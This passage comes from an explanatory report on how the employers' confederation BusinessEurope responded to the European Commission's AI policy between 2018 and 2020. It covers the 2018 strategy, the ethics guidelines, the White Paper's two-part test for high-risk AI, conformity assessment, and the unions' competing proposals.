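# BusinessEurope's responses to early EU AI policy, 2018 to 2020

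## Who is BusinessEurope, and what was the Commission proposing?

BusinessEurope is a Brussels-based confederation of national employers' and industry federations. It represents private companies of every size and industry before the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which amend and adopt them. Between 2018 and 2020 the Commission was working out whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and BusinessEurope was one of many organisations trying to influence the result.

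### The confederation

Business federations from the six founding member states of the European Economic Community set up BusinessEurope in 1958 under the French acronym UNICE. It took its present name in January 2007, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working life. BusinessEurope says on its web page *What we do* that it has 42 member federations from 36 countries, some of them outside the EU. Companies therefore belong to it indirectly, through their national federations. Eurofound put the network's reach in 2014 at no fewer than 3.8 million firms with over 60 million workers.

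The federations nominate experts to some 60 working groups, which debate proposed EU laws until they reach a consensus. BusinessEurope publishes the results as position papers, about 100 a year according to *Policy committees and working groups*. The Digital Economy Working Group currently handles AI, along with privacy law, cybersecurity and online platforms. Seven policy committees oversee the groups, and a Council of Presidents, made up of the heads of the federations, sets the general strategy. The need for consensus presumably favours wording that a machine builder, a retailer and a software company can all accept.

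Large companies can also take part more directly, as partners. BusinessEurope's *ASGroup*, an archived page from February 2020, lists 69 partner companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei alongside BASF, Shell and Volkswagen. BusinessEurope offered these partners membership in all its working groups, including those that wrote its AI papers. The offer is not evidence that any one partner shaped a particular paper.

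Unlike most lobby groups, BusinessEurope is a European social partner, one of the employers' and workers' organisations with treaty rights in EU social policy. The Commission must consult the social partners in two stages before it proposes a law in that field, as Eurofound explains in *Social partners*. They can also negotiate agreements with each other, which the Council can make binding across the EU. BusinessEurope helped create this arrangement by joining the European Trade Union Confederation and the public employers' body CEEP in asking for it in 1991, as the European Parliament recounts. The Commission's 2020 AI consultation was a different procedure, open to anyone, and being a social partner gave BusinessEurope no special right to an answer.

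BusinessEurope's closest counterpart in the AI debate was DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association of the digital technology industry. Companies join it directly, alongside national technology associations such as Germany's Bitkom and Britain's techUK. The membership list that DIGITALEUROPE (2020) attached to its reply to the Commission includes Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, as well as 18 of BusinessEurope's 69 partner companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Siemens. Unlike DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope also represents the many firms that would only ever buy AI, and it represents all of them as employers.

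### From strategy to White Paper

The Commission published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. The first of its three aims was to increase investment. The Commission estimated that public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU was €4–5 billion in the previous year, and it wanted at least €20 billion by the end of 2020 and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The second was to prepare for socio-economic change through better education and training, help for workers changing jobs, and adapted social protection.

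The third aim was "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". In 2018 the Commission's plans for this were fairly modest and did not include a new law on AI. It proposed guidance on the existing product liability rules, an analysis of emerging problems, and ethics guidelines to be worked out with outside groups.

The Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence on 14 June 2018 to write the guidelines. According to its announcement, it chose the 52 members from nearly 500 applicants in academia, business and civil society. Telecompaper (2018) listed Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW and the European consumer organisation BEUC among those represented. DIGITALEUROPE also had a seat.

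The expert group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises the seven requirements that an AI system should meet:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback if something goes wrong
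- privacy and data governance: the data are protected, of good quality, and open only to those with a legitimate reason to use them
- transparency: people know they are dealing with an AI system, and someone can trace and explain its decisions
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, other living beings and future generations
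- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress

The guidelines were not binding. They came with an assessment list, a set of questions companies could use to check their own systems, and over 350 organisations tried it out in the second half of 2019. The Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. This gave the Commission an argument for going beyond guidelines.

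In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. Her Commission took office on 1 December 2019, which put the deadline in early March 2020. On 19 February 2020, within the deadline, the Commission published a White Paper, which is a consultation document and not a draft law. Descriptions of the promise had also become weaker. In the White Paper, the Commission wrote that she had announced "a coordinated European approach" and left out the word legislation. The head of DIGITALEUROPE said the same day that the Commission had kept its promise of "a digital action plan".

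### The case for a new law

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two halves. One, on an "ecosystem of excellence", covers research, skills, funding and help for small firms. The other, on an "ecosystem of trust", sets out options for regulation, and most of the later argument was about this half.

The Commission started from the view that existing EU law already applied to AI. For example, a lender that discriminates breaks equality law whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. But the Commission saw several places where the law might fall short. Breaches are hard to prove when a system is opaque. General product safety law covers goods but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. Safety law also applies mainly to products as they are when they go on sale, whereas an AI system can change afterwards through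 updates or further learning. It also becomes unclear who is responsible when someone other than the producer adds AI to a product later.

National governments were also starting to act on their own. Malta had a voluntary certification system, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted a five-level system ranging from no regulation to bans. The European Commission feared that rules would differ from country to country. It concluded that, besides adjustments to existing laws, "a new legislation specifically on AI may be needed".

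An AI law could be horizontal or sector-specific. A horizontal law applies to a technology in every sector, much as the General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data in a hospital, a shop or a ministry. Sector-specific rules cover one field or product type, such as medical devices. A horizontal law sets the same definitions for everyone and covers uses that no sector regulator oversees, but it can impose a second set of duties on firms that are already regulated. Sector-specific rules fit the hazards of their field better but leave gaps between fields.

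The Commission's plan combined a single framework for AI with existing horizontal and sectoral laws, which would continue to govern whatever they already covered. The new duties would apply only to "high-risk" applications. The Commission called this a risk-based approach, meaning that the obligations depend on how much harm a use of AI could do.

### The test for high risk

An application would count as high-risk if it met two conditions. First, it would have to operate in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission would have the list reviewed from time to time. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector such as border control and the courts. Second, the particular use would also have to be risky. This would exclude a hospital's appointment-scheduling software, for example,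 because a scheduling fault will not normally do serious harm, even though healthcare is a risky sector. To judge a use, the Commission suggested looking at its effect on people, for instance whether it could cause injury or death, change someone's legal position, or produce effects they could not reasonably avoid.

Some uses would be high-risk in any sector. One was AI in recruitment and in other situations affecting workers' rights, so a clothing retailer that screened job applications with AI would come under the rules even though retail was not a listed high-risk sector. Another was remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, together with other intrusive surveillance. The Commission said it might also consider further uses affecting consumer rights.

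The two-part test did not fully settle which uses counted as high-risk. Finance was not among the example sectors, yet the Commission used the refusal of a credit card application to illustrate human oversight of high-risk systems. Much would depend on the final list of sectors and on who decided whether a use was risky enough.

### Requirements, checks and labels

Developers of high-risk systems would have to train them on data broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous failures and unlawful discrimination. They would have to keep records of the data and of how they built and tested each system, and in some cases keep the data sets themselves. Users would receive clear information about a system's capabilities, accuracy and limits. Systems would have to be robust, cope with errors and resist attack. A human would have to oversee them, for example by approving each decision before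 it took effect, reviewing it afterwards, or having a stop button. Remote biometric identification would face specific requirements.

Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, sometimes the developer and sometimes the "deployer" (the organisation using the system). Companies based outside the EU would have to comply if they offered products or services inside it.

The Commission wanted to enforce some of these requirements through a prior conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product complies with the law. The assessment could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the training data. If a product already went through such a check, the AI assessment would become part of it. One of the models the Commission cited was a 2008 decision that is part of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product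 safety laws.

Under that framework, the law sets only "essential requirements", which are the results a product must achieve, such as keeping an operator's hands away from moving parts. European standards bodies then write technical standards that describe how to achieve them. Manufacturers may choose another method, but those who follow the officially recognised standards are legally presumed to comply. Manufacturers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for many products, but an outside organisation, known as a notified body, must take part for riskier ones. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, the two letters found on most toys and electrical goods in Europe. National authorities check products once they are on the market.

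A packaging machine is an ordinary case. The Machinery Directive of 2006 is slightly older than the framework but works in much the same way. The manufacturer considers how people will use and misuse the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and changes the design or adds guards. Then it repeats the exercise until the risk is low enough. A recognised standard, EN ISO 12100, provides the method, as DIGITALEUROPE points out. No authority has to approve an ordinary packaging machine before it goes on sale. If the machine has an AI camera that stops the blade when a hand comes near, the same assessment has to cover the camera. (Cars are different, although DIGITALEUROPE placed them under this framework: they go through type-approval, in which a public authority certifies the model before anyone can sell it.)

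AI is hard to fit into this system, and the Commission acknowledged some of the difficulties. A system that keeps learning might need repeated assessments. Some duties, such as giving information to users, are poorly suited to a check before sale. A system that failed because of its training data might need retraining. No existing procedure covered recruitment software, so a new one would be needed. The Commission also suggested that notified bodies could carry out the assessments and argued that independent checks would increase trust. This suggests a stricter approach than the self-assessment open to the maker of a packaging machine.

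The Commission suggested a voluntary labelling scheme for AI outside the high-risk class. A company that chose to meet either the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the scheme would receive a quality label to show its customers. Once it used the label, it would be legally bound to meet those requirements.

A separate report, published with the White Paper, dealt with compensation for harm. The Product Liability Directive, a 1985 law that the EU has since replaced, made producers liable for damage caused by defective products. The injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the product is a self-driving car whose decisions nobody can easily reconstruct. The Commission asked whether to amend the directive, and whether to ease the burden of proof under national liability rules.

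### The consultation

The Commission opened the consultation on 19 February 2020, the day it published the White Paper, with a deadline of 19 May. It extended this to 31 May and then to 14 June, as Agence Europe (2020) reported. Respondents could fill in an online questionnaire and send written papers. The questions covered support for AI, the options for regulation, and safety and liability, according to the Commission's page of results. The Commission was to propose legislation once officials had analysed the replies and assessed the likely effects of the options. It had planned its follow-up proposals for the last quarter of 2020, but Agence Europe reported that a revised draft of its work programme would delay them to the first quarter of 2021.

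## What did BusinessEurope ask for in 2018 and 2019?

Between April 2018 and July 2019, BusinessEurope mainly asked the EU to apply its existing laws to AI before writing new ones. It argued this first for robots, then for AI in general.

### The robotics paper

BusinessEurope published its strategy paper *Robotics and automation* on 9 April 2018, about two weeks before the Commission's AI strategy. BusinessEurope thought Europe was doing better in robotics than many people assumed. It put Europe's share of the world market at 32%, and estimated that Europe produced about a quarter of all industrial robots and half of all professional service robots. But sales in Asia were growing fast, by 19% in 2016. BusinessEurope expected AI to let robots learn and make their own decisions, and wanted regulation to encourage this.

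In the introduction and key messages, BusinessEurope proposed that regulators start by applying existing law to robots. Experiments and specific use cases would then show whether that law had gaps, and the EU would fill any gaps with the same rules in every member state. BusinessEurope wanted regulation to expand only where "real market failures" occurred. The reasoning is presumably that nobody can tell in advance which rules a new technology will make inadequate, and that a law written too early may make products more expensive while guarding against a danger that never appears.

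A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, left alone, produce a bad result, as when a factory does not pay for the pollution it causes. This test is narrower than the one the Commission later used. For example, if recruitment software rejects women, the employer and the software company may both be happy with the deal. An economist could perhaps call that a market failure too, but the main objection is that the applicants have a right to equal treatment.

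On liability, BusinessEurope pointed out that robots can have sensors, a kill switch and auditing technology, so that people can step in and check what the robot did. It accepted that robots would become more autonomous and that this might cause problems. It wanted an in-depth analysis of the existing rules before lawmakers adapted liability in the sectors that needed it. Under this approach, lawmakers could fix a gap in the rules for surgical robots without changing the law for robot vacuum cleaners.

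The maker of a robot, the factory that runs it and the company that maintains it may all have a claim to the data it records. BusinessEurope asked for clear rules on who owns this data and who may use it, but wanted the firms to settle the matter themselves by contract. It argued that one rule for everyone would fit badly because the firms share responsibilities that shift over time. It wanted legislation to be discussed only after a thorough analysis of each sector's interests. The weak point of relying on contracts is that a small factory buying a robot from a large manufacturer may lack the bargaining power to change the terms on data.

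BusinessEurope argued in most detail against a robot tax, a levy on companies that replace workers with machines. The European Parliament had already rejected the idea in February 2017, and the robot makers' association welcomed that decision in *EUnited Robotics warns against over regulation* (2017). BusinessEurope called the tax a job killer that would discourage firms from developing and installing robots. It also objected that setting the tax by comparing a robot's efficiency with a person's would be unfair, that a robot is difficult to separate from its production line, and that companies could stay within national tax thresholds by "paying" their robots a minimum amount. It thought education would do more than taxation to keep people in work.

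Most of the practical objections apply to a tax that treats each robot as an employee, but not to alternatives such as cutting tax relief on machinery, which doesn't require anyone to count robots. Christie (2021), writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, agreed that the most simplistic versions of a robot tax are easy to dismiss, but still thought the idea worth considering because automation has costs that some part of society will have to pay.

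BusinessEurope argued that robots need not cause mass unemployment, citing Germany, Sweden and Denmark, which had many manufacturing robots and low unemployment. These examples show that the two can coexist, but not how robots affect employment in poorer countries or what happened to the workers whose tasks they took over. BusinessEurope added that robots could fill labour shortages in healthcare and farming and bring back production that had moved abroad.

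Patrick Grant, BusinessEurope's digital economy adviser, told a Brussels conference on 30 May 2018 that "AI does not equal job loss", according to the newsletter BusinessEurope (2018) published that week. He said tasks might change, but people could leave dangerous or tedious duties for more rewarding ones. Companies would have to provide lifelong learning, he said, and governments would have to help close the gap in digital skills.

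### The reaction to the Commission's strategy

The Commission's strategy of 25 April 2018 promised investment and guidance but no AI law, so BusinessEurope had little to oppose. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported that the strategy was fairly well received, and named BusinessEurope and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) among those who welcomed it. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted more concrete action on liability and safety.

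BusinessEurope's director general, Markus Beyrer, disagreed with BEUC about liability. In BusinessEurope's *Europe favours a responsible Digital Single Market* (2018), a press release issued the same day, he called the existing liability framework "fit for purpose". He said that completely autonomous systems might need adapted rules in the future, but "we are not there yet". He repeated that legislation was needed only for real market failures, and that companies should settle access to data by contract.

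Sixteen days earlier BusinessEurope had asked for an in-depth analysis of whether the existing rules were fit for purpose. Beyrer now said that they were, although the Commission had only just published its working paper on the subject and had yet to write its guidance on the Product Liability Directive. He may have meant only that the products then on sale caused no difficulty. That is plausible for an industrial robot that repeats one movement behind a fence, but less so for opaque systems, since proving a defect can be hard long before a system is completely autonomous. In January 2019 BusinessEurope's internal market director, Martynas Barysas, told a European Parliament hearing that the directive was still fit for purpose, according to another of the organisation's newsletters (BusinessEurope, 2019).

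Beyrer also supported the Commission's plan for an expert group. He said that new technologies need public trust and that everyone involved should discuss the challenges of AI.

At the end of the press release, BusinessEurope accused the Commission of promoting AI with its strategy while "hampering" it through the ePrivacy proposal, a draft law on the privacy of electronic communications. BusinessEurope explained its objection in the January 2019 newsletter, saying that relying too heavily on consent as the legal basis for using data would reduce the benefits of AI. Developers often need large amounts of data, and they collect less if they must ask each person first.

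### The expert group and its guidelines

BusinessEurope wanted to join the expert group. In the newsletter that covered Grant's speech, it wrote that it had "cited our interest" in joining. The Commission had closed applications on 9 April, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so BusinessEurope was probably referring to an application it had already made.

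BusinessEurope did not get a seat on the expert group (AI HLEG). The official membership list at the end of the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 does not include it, but does include Iris Plöger of BDI, the federation of German industry and a member of BusinessEurope. The European Banking Federation, the Digital SME Alliance and Orgalime, which represents engineering companies, also had seats. So did Google and IBM, which were BusinessEurope partners by 2020.

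Business in general was well represented. Breton (2022), answering a European Parliament question for the Commission, put the group's final membership at 50, including 23 from industry. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 26 business representatives among 56 members, probably because it included people who had left. ETUC, BusinessEurope's counterpart for workers, did have a seat, but EUobserver reported that it got in only after one of its member unions withdrew to make room. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, told EUobserver that industry representatives, whom the article does not identify, had threatened to leave if the guidelines called any uses of AI "non-negotiable".

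In January 2019 BusinessEurope nevertheless wrote that it was "aiding the drafting" of the guidelines in the expert group, but it did not explain in what capacity. People without a seat could sometimes take part. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) describes a meeting that observers, reserve candidates and a few invited experts attended. BusinessEurope may have contributed in this way, or through BDI.

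The expert group accepted comments on its draft until 1 February 2019. There is no known submission from BusinessEurope. Other trade associations replied, including the Association for Financial Markets in Europe in its *Consultation Response* (2019), but their replies do not show what BusinessEurope thought of the draft.

### "Not a policy area itself"

BusinessEurope's *Artificial Intelligence recommendations* (2019) is dated 31 July, the month in which von der Leyen promised legislation. Six of its ten key messages are mainly about what companies need in order to develop and use AI, such as data, skilled workers, secure infrastructure and research funding. The EU was negotiating its next long-term budget, and BusinessEurope wanted governments to treat the €9.2 billion planned for the Digital Europe programme as a minimum. The other four messages are about law. (The ten messages summarise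 a longer paper, so a point missing from them may still be in the full text.)

BusinessEurope wrote that AI is "a collection of technologies and not a policy area itself", and that laws in several policy areas already regulate it. It wanted Europe to apply those laws first. It argued that because AI and its applications vary so much, a "one-size-fits-all framework" would be problematic or might stifle opportunities. BusinessEurope was as confident about liability as Beyrer had been, and described the existing frameworks as appropriate and legally certain.

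The key message on variety is a single sentence, but the reasoning behind it is easy to fill in. AI includes both the packaging machine's safety camera and software that sorts job applications, and these need different safeguards because they can do different kinds of harm. Requiring a person to approve every decision makes sense when the decision is to reject an applicant, but it would be dangerous on the packaging machine, where the blade has to stop before anyone could press a button. Any single list of duties would therefore be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

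This is a good argument against giving every AI system the same duties, but it does not rule out a single law with graded duties. Such a law could use the same definitions everywhere and require human approval only for certain decisions. The expert group's draft guidelines already took a similar approach, with one assessment list for all AI that would be adapted to each use. The group planned versions for medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums and law enforcement. At the September 2018 workshop, the European Commission recorded agreement that any common principles would have to be translated for each use case.

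Industry bodies drew different conclusions from this. In *Europe's technology industries call for stronger sectoral approach in future EU guidelines* (2019), Orgalim (formerly Orgalime) accepted the final guidelines as a general framework but called for a stronger sectoral approach. In June 2019 the expert group recommended risk-based governance and a mapping of existing EU law, as reported in Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) also called for risk-based policy-making that November. In its July key messages, BusinessEurope neither supported nor rejected grading duties by risk.

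BusinessEurope's views on other laws also make it hard to read the variety argument as a case against all horizontal legislation, since variety alone would have ruled out those laws too. The Product Liability Directive, which it defended, applied the same test of defectiveness to a toaster and a car. According to BusinessEurope, Grant credited the GDPR and the Cybersecurity Act in January 2019 with promoting transparency and security in AI, and both laws apply across sectors. Barysas praised the Cybersecurity Act for preventing fragmentation between countries.

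The claim that AI is not a policy area leads to a better objection, which graded duties do not fully answer. It makes little difference to women rejected by recruitment software whether the software is a neural network or a list of rules written by a programmer. Equality law covers both, but an AI law has to draw a line between them, and participants at the September 2018 workshop noted that the line is blurry. Some of the experts there thought AI should not be treated differently from other software, and some wanted no new regulation at all.

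However, machine learning systems are opaque and can change after sale, which causes problems in many fields. Addressing these problems separately in each sector's law would repeat the same work. "Existing law first" also depends on someone noticing when existing law fails. An applicant who cannot find out how software ranked her is unlikely to bring the court case that would reveal the gap.

BusinessEurope later accepted duties that vary with risk. In 2020 it agreed to binding requirements for high-risk AI, and its *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) welcomed the Commission's risk-based approach. This suggests that in 2019 it objected mainly to imposing the same duties on all AI. However, the Commission had already proposed the law by 2021, so rejecting the whole idea would have been harder.

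### The unions' case for legislation

Trade unions wanted a law much earlier. In January 2019, industriAll Europe, a federation of unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, published *Artificial Intelligence*, which called for legislation to set the general framework for AI. The paper left the details to collective agreements, works councils, national laws or other means, because labour relations differ so much between countries.

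industriAll Europe was particularly worried about surveillance. A supervisor cannot watch everyone all the time, even with cameras, and this leaves workers some freedom in how they do their jobs. AI can watch all of them continuously and flag every departure from instructions. The federation therefore wanted managers to reach agreement with unions or works councils on what data they collect, how they measure performance, how often the system makes mistakes and how a worker can challenge it. Works councils would get the means to hire their own data scientists, and each company would have a "data accountant" to report every year on its use of AI.

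industriAll Europe also believed existing law had a gap. On its reading, the GDPR prohibited employers from processing data that openly stated a worker's health or union membership, but did not stop them from using software to guess, for example by inferring union membership from a worker's contacts with a shop steward. It wanted a ban on employers making such predictions. It did not accept individual consent as a safeguard, because new recruits might have to sign a consent form to get the job.

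industriAll Europe's most drastic proposal was to prohibit machine learning in decisions about people, and in safety-critical equipment such as trains and aircraft, unless the system was explainable. Managers will be blamed if they overrule the software and turn out to be wrong, but not if they follow it, so in practice the software ends up making almost all the decisions. Because industriAll Europe also described neural networks as a complete "black box", its proposal comes close to banning them in recruitment, rail and aviation, which is the sort of broad rule BusinessEurope feared. To reduce the problem, industriAll Europe suggested that engineers could use ordinary equations to model whatever science already understands, and neural networks only for the rest.

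BusinessEurope and industriAll Europe also disagreed about data. BusinessEurope wanted contracts to govern its use, and Beyrer had stressed the need to protect investments. industriAll Europe answered this kind of argument by saying that sensors are cheap, collecting data takes almost no investment, and the data contain workers' professional experience. It proposed mandatory licensing, which would stop companies from keeping machine-collected data to themselves.

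BusinessEurope wanted employers to remain liable by default for accidents at work, even if a machine goes on learning after the employer has bought it. One option was to adapt the law on animals, under which owners may have to pay for damage they could not have predicted.

BusinessEurope and industriAll Europe agreed more about jobs. industriAll Europe expected AI to raise productivity and did not object. It gave the example of a steel rolling mill, which wastes around 3% of its material when a skilled workforce or an AI system is in control, and up to 25% when the workforce is unskilled. But BusinessEurope spoke of machines taking over dangerous and tedious tasks, while industriAll Europe expected AI to take over tasks that depend on experience, such as those of maintenance workers, lawyers and doctors. If industriAll Europe was right, the workers affected already have valuable skills, and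 telling them to retrain is less reassuring. Both organisations wanted more training, and industriAll Europe wanted it to be an individual right, along with a European fund for the workers and regions that lost out.

In its published messages, BusinessEurope suggested kill switches and auditing technology for safety, and GDPR compliance, anonymisation and encryption for privacy. Beyond its general preference for existing law, it did not address the surveillance of workers or software that helps decide whom to promote or dismiss. It also did not say whether employers should have to consult workers before introducing AI, a surprising omission for an employers' confederation.

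## How did BusinessEurope respond to the 2020 White Paper?

BusinessEurope first reacted on 19 February 2020 with a warning about competitiveness, and published a detailed position on 15 July. By then it accepted that some AI should have to meet binding requirements before being sold. It had not asked for such requirements in 2018 or 2019, and it tried to keep them narrow.

### First reactions

In BusinessEurope's *Europe’s digital masterplan* (2020), a press release issued the same day as the White Paper, Markus Beyrer said that Europe had to balance "open innovation and societal protection". If it failed, he expected "a future where it is common place to buy superior AI solutions" from abroad. He did not say which of the Commission's proposals might upset the balance. BusinessEurope also put Europe's investment gap with the United States and China at €190 billion a year. That figure must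 cover far more than AI, since the European Commission put AI investment in 2016 at €3.2 billion in Europe and about €12.1 billion in North America.

Foreign suppliers would have had to meet the new rules too, so the rules would not have favoured imports directly. Beyrer's worry is stronger when applied to how firms develop AI. In a July newsletter, BusinessEurope (2020) argued that companies in other regions have large markets and "relatively relaxed conditions to experiment within", so their technology will improve faster. They could then adapt a proven product to European rules, whereas a European start-up selling at home would face those rules from its first sale. The Commission, by contrast, thought that a lack of trust was holding AI back and that clear rules would speed up its adoption. Neither side estimated the size of the effect it expected.

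Patrick Grant, BusinessEurope's digital economy adviser, was blunter in a February newsletter. He wrote that Europe had become "a front runner in digital regulation rather than innovation itself" (BusinessEurope, 2020). But he left open whether the GDPR had held European companies back, and most of the causes he gave for Europe's slowness were problems other than too many rules, including poor enforcement of existing rules, a fragmented single market, a shortage of digital skills, and investors' fear of failure. A single EU law on AI might even reduce the fragmentation.

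Grant also described AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, as an American program in which Europe had "little to no visible hand". This was wrong, because DeepMind built AlphaGo in London while Britain was still in the EU, although Google had bought the company in 2014. This suggests that Europe had more trouble keeping its AI companies than developing new technology.

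At a conference that week, someone asked BusinessEurope's internal market director, Martynas Barysas, whether Europe could lead the world through digital regulation. He said it could not without an environment that favoured innovation and investment. According to BusinessEurope, he also called for a "coherent and principles-based framework" that authorities could enforce. None of the three men rejected the plan for binding rules on high-risk AI in these published remarks.

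### The July position paper

BusinessEurope's position paper, *AI* (2020), shares the White Paper's subtitle, "A European approach to excellence and trust". Five of its seven key messages are about law, compared with four of ten in 2019. In the other two, BusinessEurope asks the EU to keep "excellence" in mind when it regulates and to fund areas such as 5G, cybersecurity, research and digital skills.

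BusinessEurope dated the paper a month after the consultation closed. The European Commission's questionnaire (2020) let respondents attach a document, so BusinessEurope may have sent an earlier version, but no reply from BusinessEurope is known. Many other companies and trade associations replied. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), a study of the published responses, found that about 40% came from business.

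BusinessEurope's paper came early enough to affect policy. Eight days after the paper's date, the Commission published four options, ranging from no change to binding criteria for all AI, and invited comments until 10 September, as reported in Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020).

The key messages do not mention conformity assessment, recruitment software or remote biometric identification, though the full paper may. Conformity assessment matters most of the three for companies' costs, because hiring an outside body to examine a product is usually more expensive than checking it in-house.

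### Adjusting existing laws first

BusinessEurope called AI "a suite of technologies in its early stages". It suggested that the EU assess existing laws for gaps and adjust those laws before making new ones. BusinessEurope had made a similar point in 2019. The European Commission also called AI "a collection of technologies" in the White Paper, but still considered a new law.

The Commission had already started the assessment that BusinessEurope wanted. One of its examples was a child's smartwatch that does no direct harm but is so insecure that a stranger could use it to reach the child. Safety authorities may find it hard to intervene because the danger does not come from the watch itself. Legislators could fix this by amending product safety law. Recruitment software is harder to address because it has no product safety law of its own.

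The main disagreement was therefore about order, with the Commission considering amendments and a new law together and BusinessEurope wanting the amendments first. Waiting would spare companies the cost of complying with an AI law that the amendments might make partly redundant, but people already harmed by AI would wait longer for protection. For example, the Commission cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that some facial analysis programs rarely misidentified the gender of lighter-skinned men but often misidentified that of darker-skinned women.

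BusinessEurope did not insist strongly on this order. It called the review "a good first step", and its key messages no longer included the 2018 condition that regulation should expand only where there were "real market failures". It also described what a new law should look like.

### Which AI would be high-risk

BusinessEurope wanted any new law to set "market access requirements" only for high-risk AI. These are the conditions a product must meet before a company may sell it. The Commission had also proposed limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk uses, so on this point BusinessEurope accepted the basic structure of the White Paper. This was compatible with its 2019 objection to one-size-fits-all rules, since most AI would face no new duties.

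BusinessEurope disagreed with the Commission about what "high-risk" should mean. The Commission proposed a two-part test, first of the sector and then of the use, and a use could qualify because of its possible effect on one person, such as injury or a change in legal position. BusinessEurope wanted the definition to focus on uses that could cause the "highest and most widespread societal damage". Under that definition, software that balances a national power grid would easily qualify, but a surgical robot that could kill a patient might not, because it operates on one person at a time.

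Recruitment software that rejects women does limited damage at one employer, but widespread damage if thousands of employers buy it. The European Commission similarly warned that a bias could affect many more people when it is built into AI. Counting everyone a product affects across all its buyers would bring more AI under the rules, but a product might then become high-risk simply by selling well. Its maker could not be sure while designing it whether it would be high-risk, which conflicts with the legal certainty that BusinessEurope also asked for.

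A narrow reading would benefit companies whose AI can seriously harm only a few people. Those people would have to rely on existing law, often after they had been harmed. However, BusinessEurope called its proposal "a pragmatic start", which leaves room to extend the rules later.

The Commission also wanted to treat recruitment AI and remote biometric identification as high-risk in every sector. In *Deploying AI EU to find right balance to build trust*, World Employment Confederation-Europe, the employment agencies' federation, called the classification of all recruitment AI as high-risk "insufficiently substantiated and specific". BusinessEurope took neither side in its key messages.

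### One set of safety rules per product

BusinessEurope's most distinctive demand was about products that already have their own safety law. Under the White Paper, makers of these products would go through one conformity assessment but have to satisfy both that law and the AI law. BusinessEurope wanted only one law to apply, either the new one or the existing sector law under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product safety.

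The case for this is fairly strong, because two laws can use the same word differently, and the Commission acknowledged that other EU legislation might categorise risks in its own way. One law might treat a machine's safety camera as an ordinary component while another treats it as high-risk AI. The machine's builder might then need two sets of documents and not know which law to follow if they conflicted. Industry groups were still making this complaint about the draft AI Act three years later, in *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023).

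Applying only the sector law would remove the overlap, but it would also drop any requirement found only in the AI law unless legislators added it to the sector law. They would have to do this for machinery, toys, lifts and other products, which would remain under the older rules until the changes were made.

BusinessEurope did not say in its key messages which law should apply when both could. For most physical products, the only realistic choice is the product law, because an AI law cannot replace the rules on a machine's blades or a scanner's radiation. An "either/or" rule would therefore have taken most AI in physical products out of the new law, leaving it to cover things like recruitment software. Manufacturers would have gained the most, far more than the software companies and employers that BusinessEurope also represents.

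### Two systems in a hospital

A program that looks for tumours in medical scans would be high-risk under the White Paper, because healthcare is a risky sector and missing a tumour can kill someone. It would also be a medical device, as is any software that its maker intends for medical purposes. The maker would follow the medical-device rules and whatever the AI law required on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

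The European Commission pointed out that AI raises different safety and legal questions when it informs a doctor, informs a patient directly or performs a medical task on a patient. It was still examining these questions.

Under BusinessEurope's scheme, the program would presumably come under medical-device law alone. The maker would still need clinical evidence that the program worked, but would not have to use representative training data unless legislators added that requirement to the device law. If the program had been trained mostly on scans of men and missed more tumours in women, a good clinical evaluation would reveal the problem, but one that measured only average accuracy might not. The maker would save money and deal with regulators who understand clinical evidence, but women would bear more of the risk.

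The Commission had already excluded appointment-scheduling software, and BusinessEurope's narrower definition would also exclude it. Under either scheme, the supplier would have no new duties, though data protection and equality law would still apply.

The Commission wrote only that a scheduling fault will "normally" do no serious harm, and some scheduling software could be more harmful. For example, it might predict which patients will miss their appointments and double-book their slots. If it wrongly predicts that poorer patients will not turn up, they will wait longer for treatment. Scheduling is probably not a medical purpose, so medical device law would not cover the software. The Commission's test might cover it if the delays were bad enough, but a longer wait is hardly the "highest" societal damage. The two definitions are most likely to give different results in cases like this one,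 where the harm is moderate and the people affected may never notice it.

### Labels and liability

The Commission proposed a voluntary label for AI outside the high-risk class, as a single EU scheme set up by law. BusinessEurope agreed that a label "could be useful", but wanted a "bottom-up approach" that identified minimum criteria for organisations in the same "ecosystem". It wrote of "each scheme", so it seems to have expected several.

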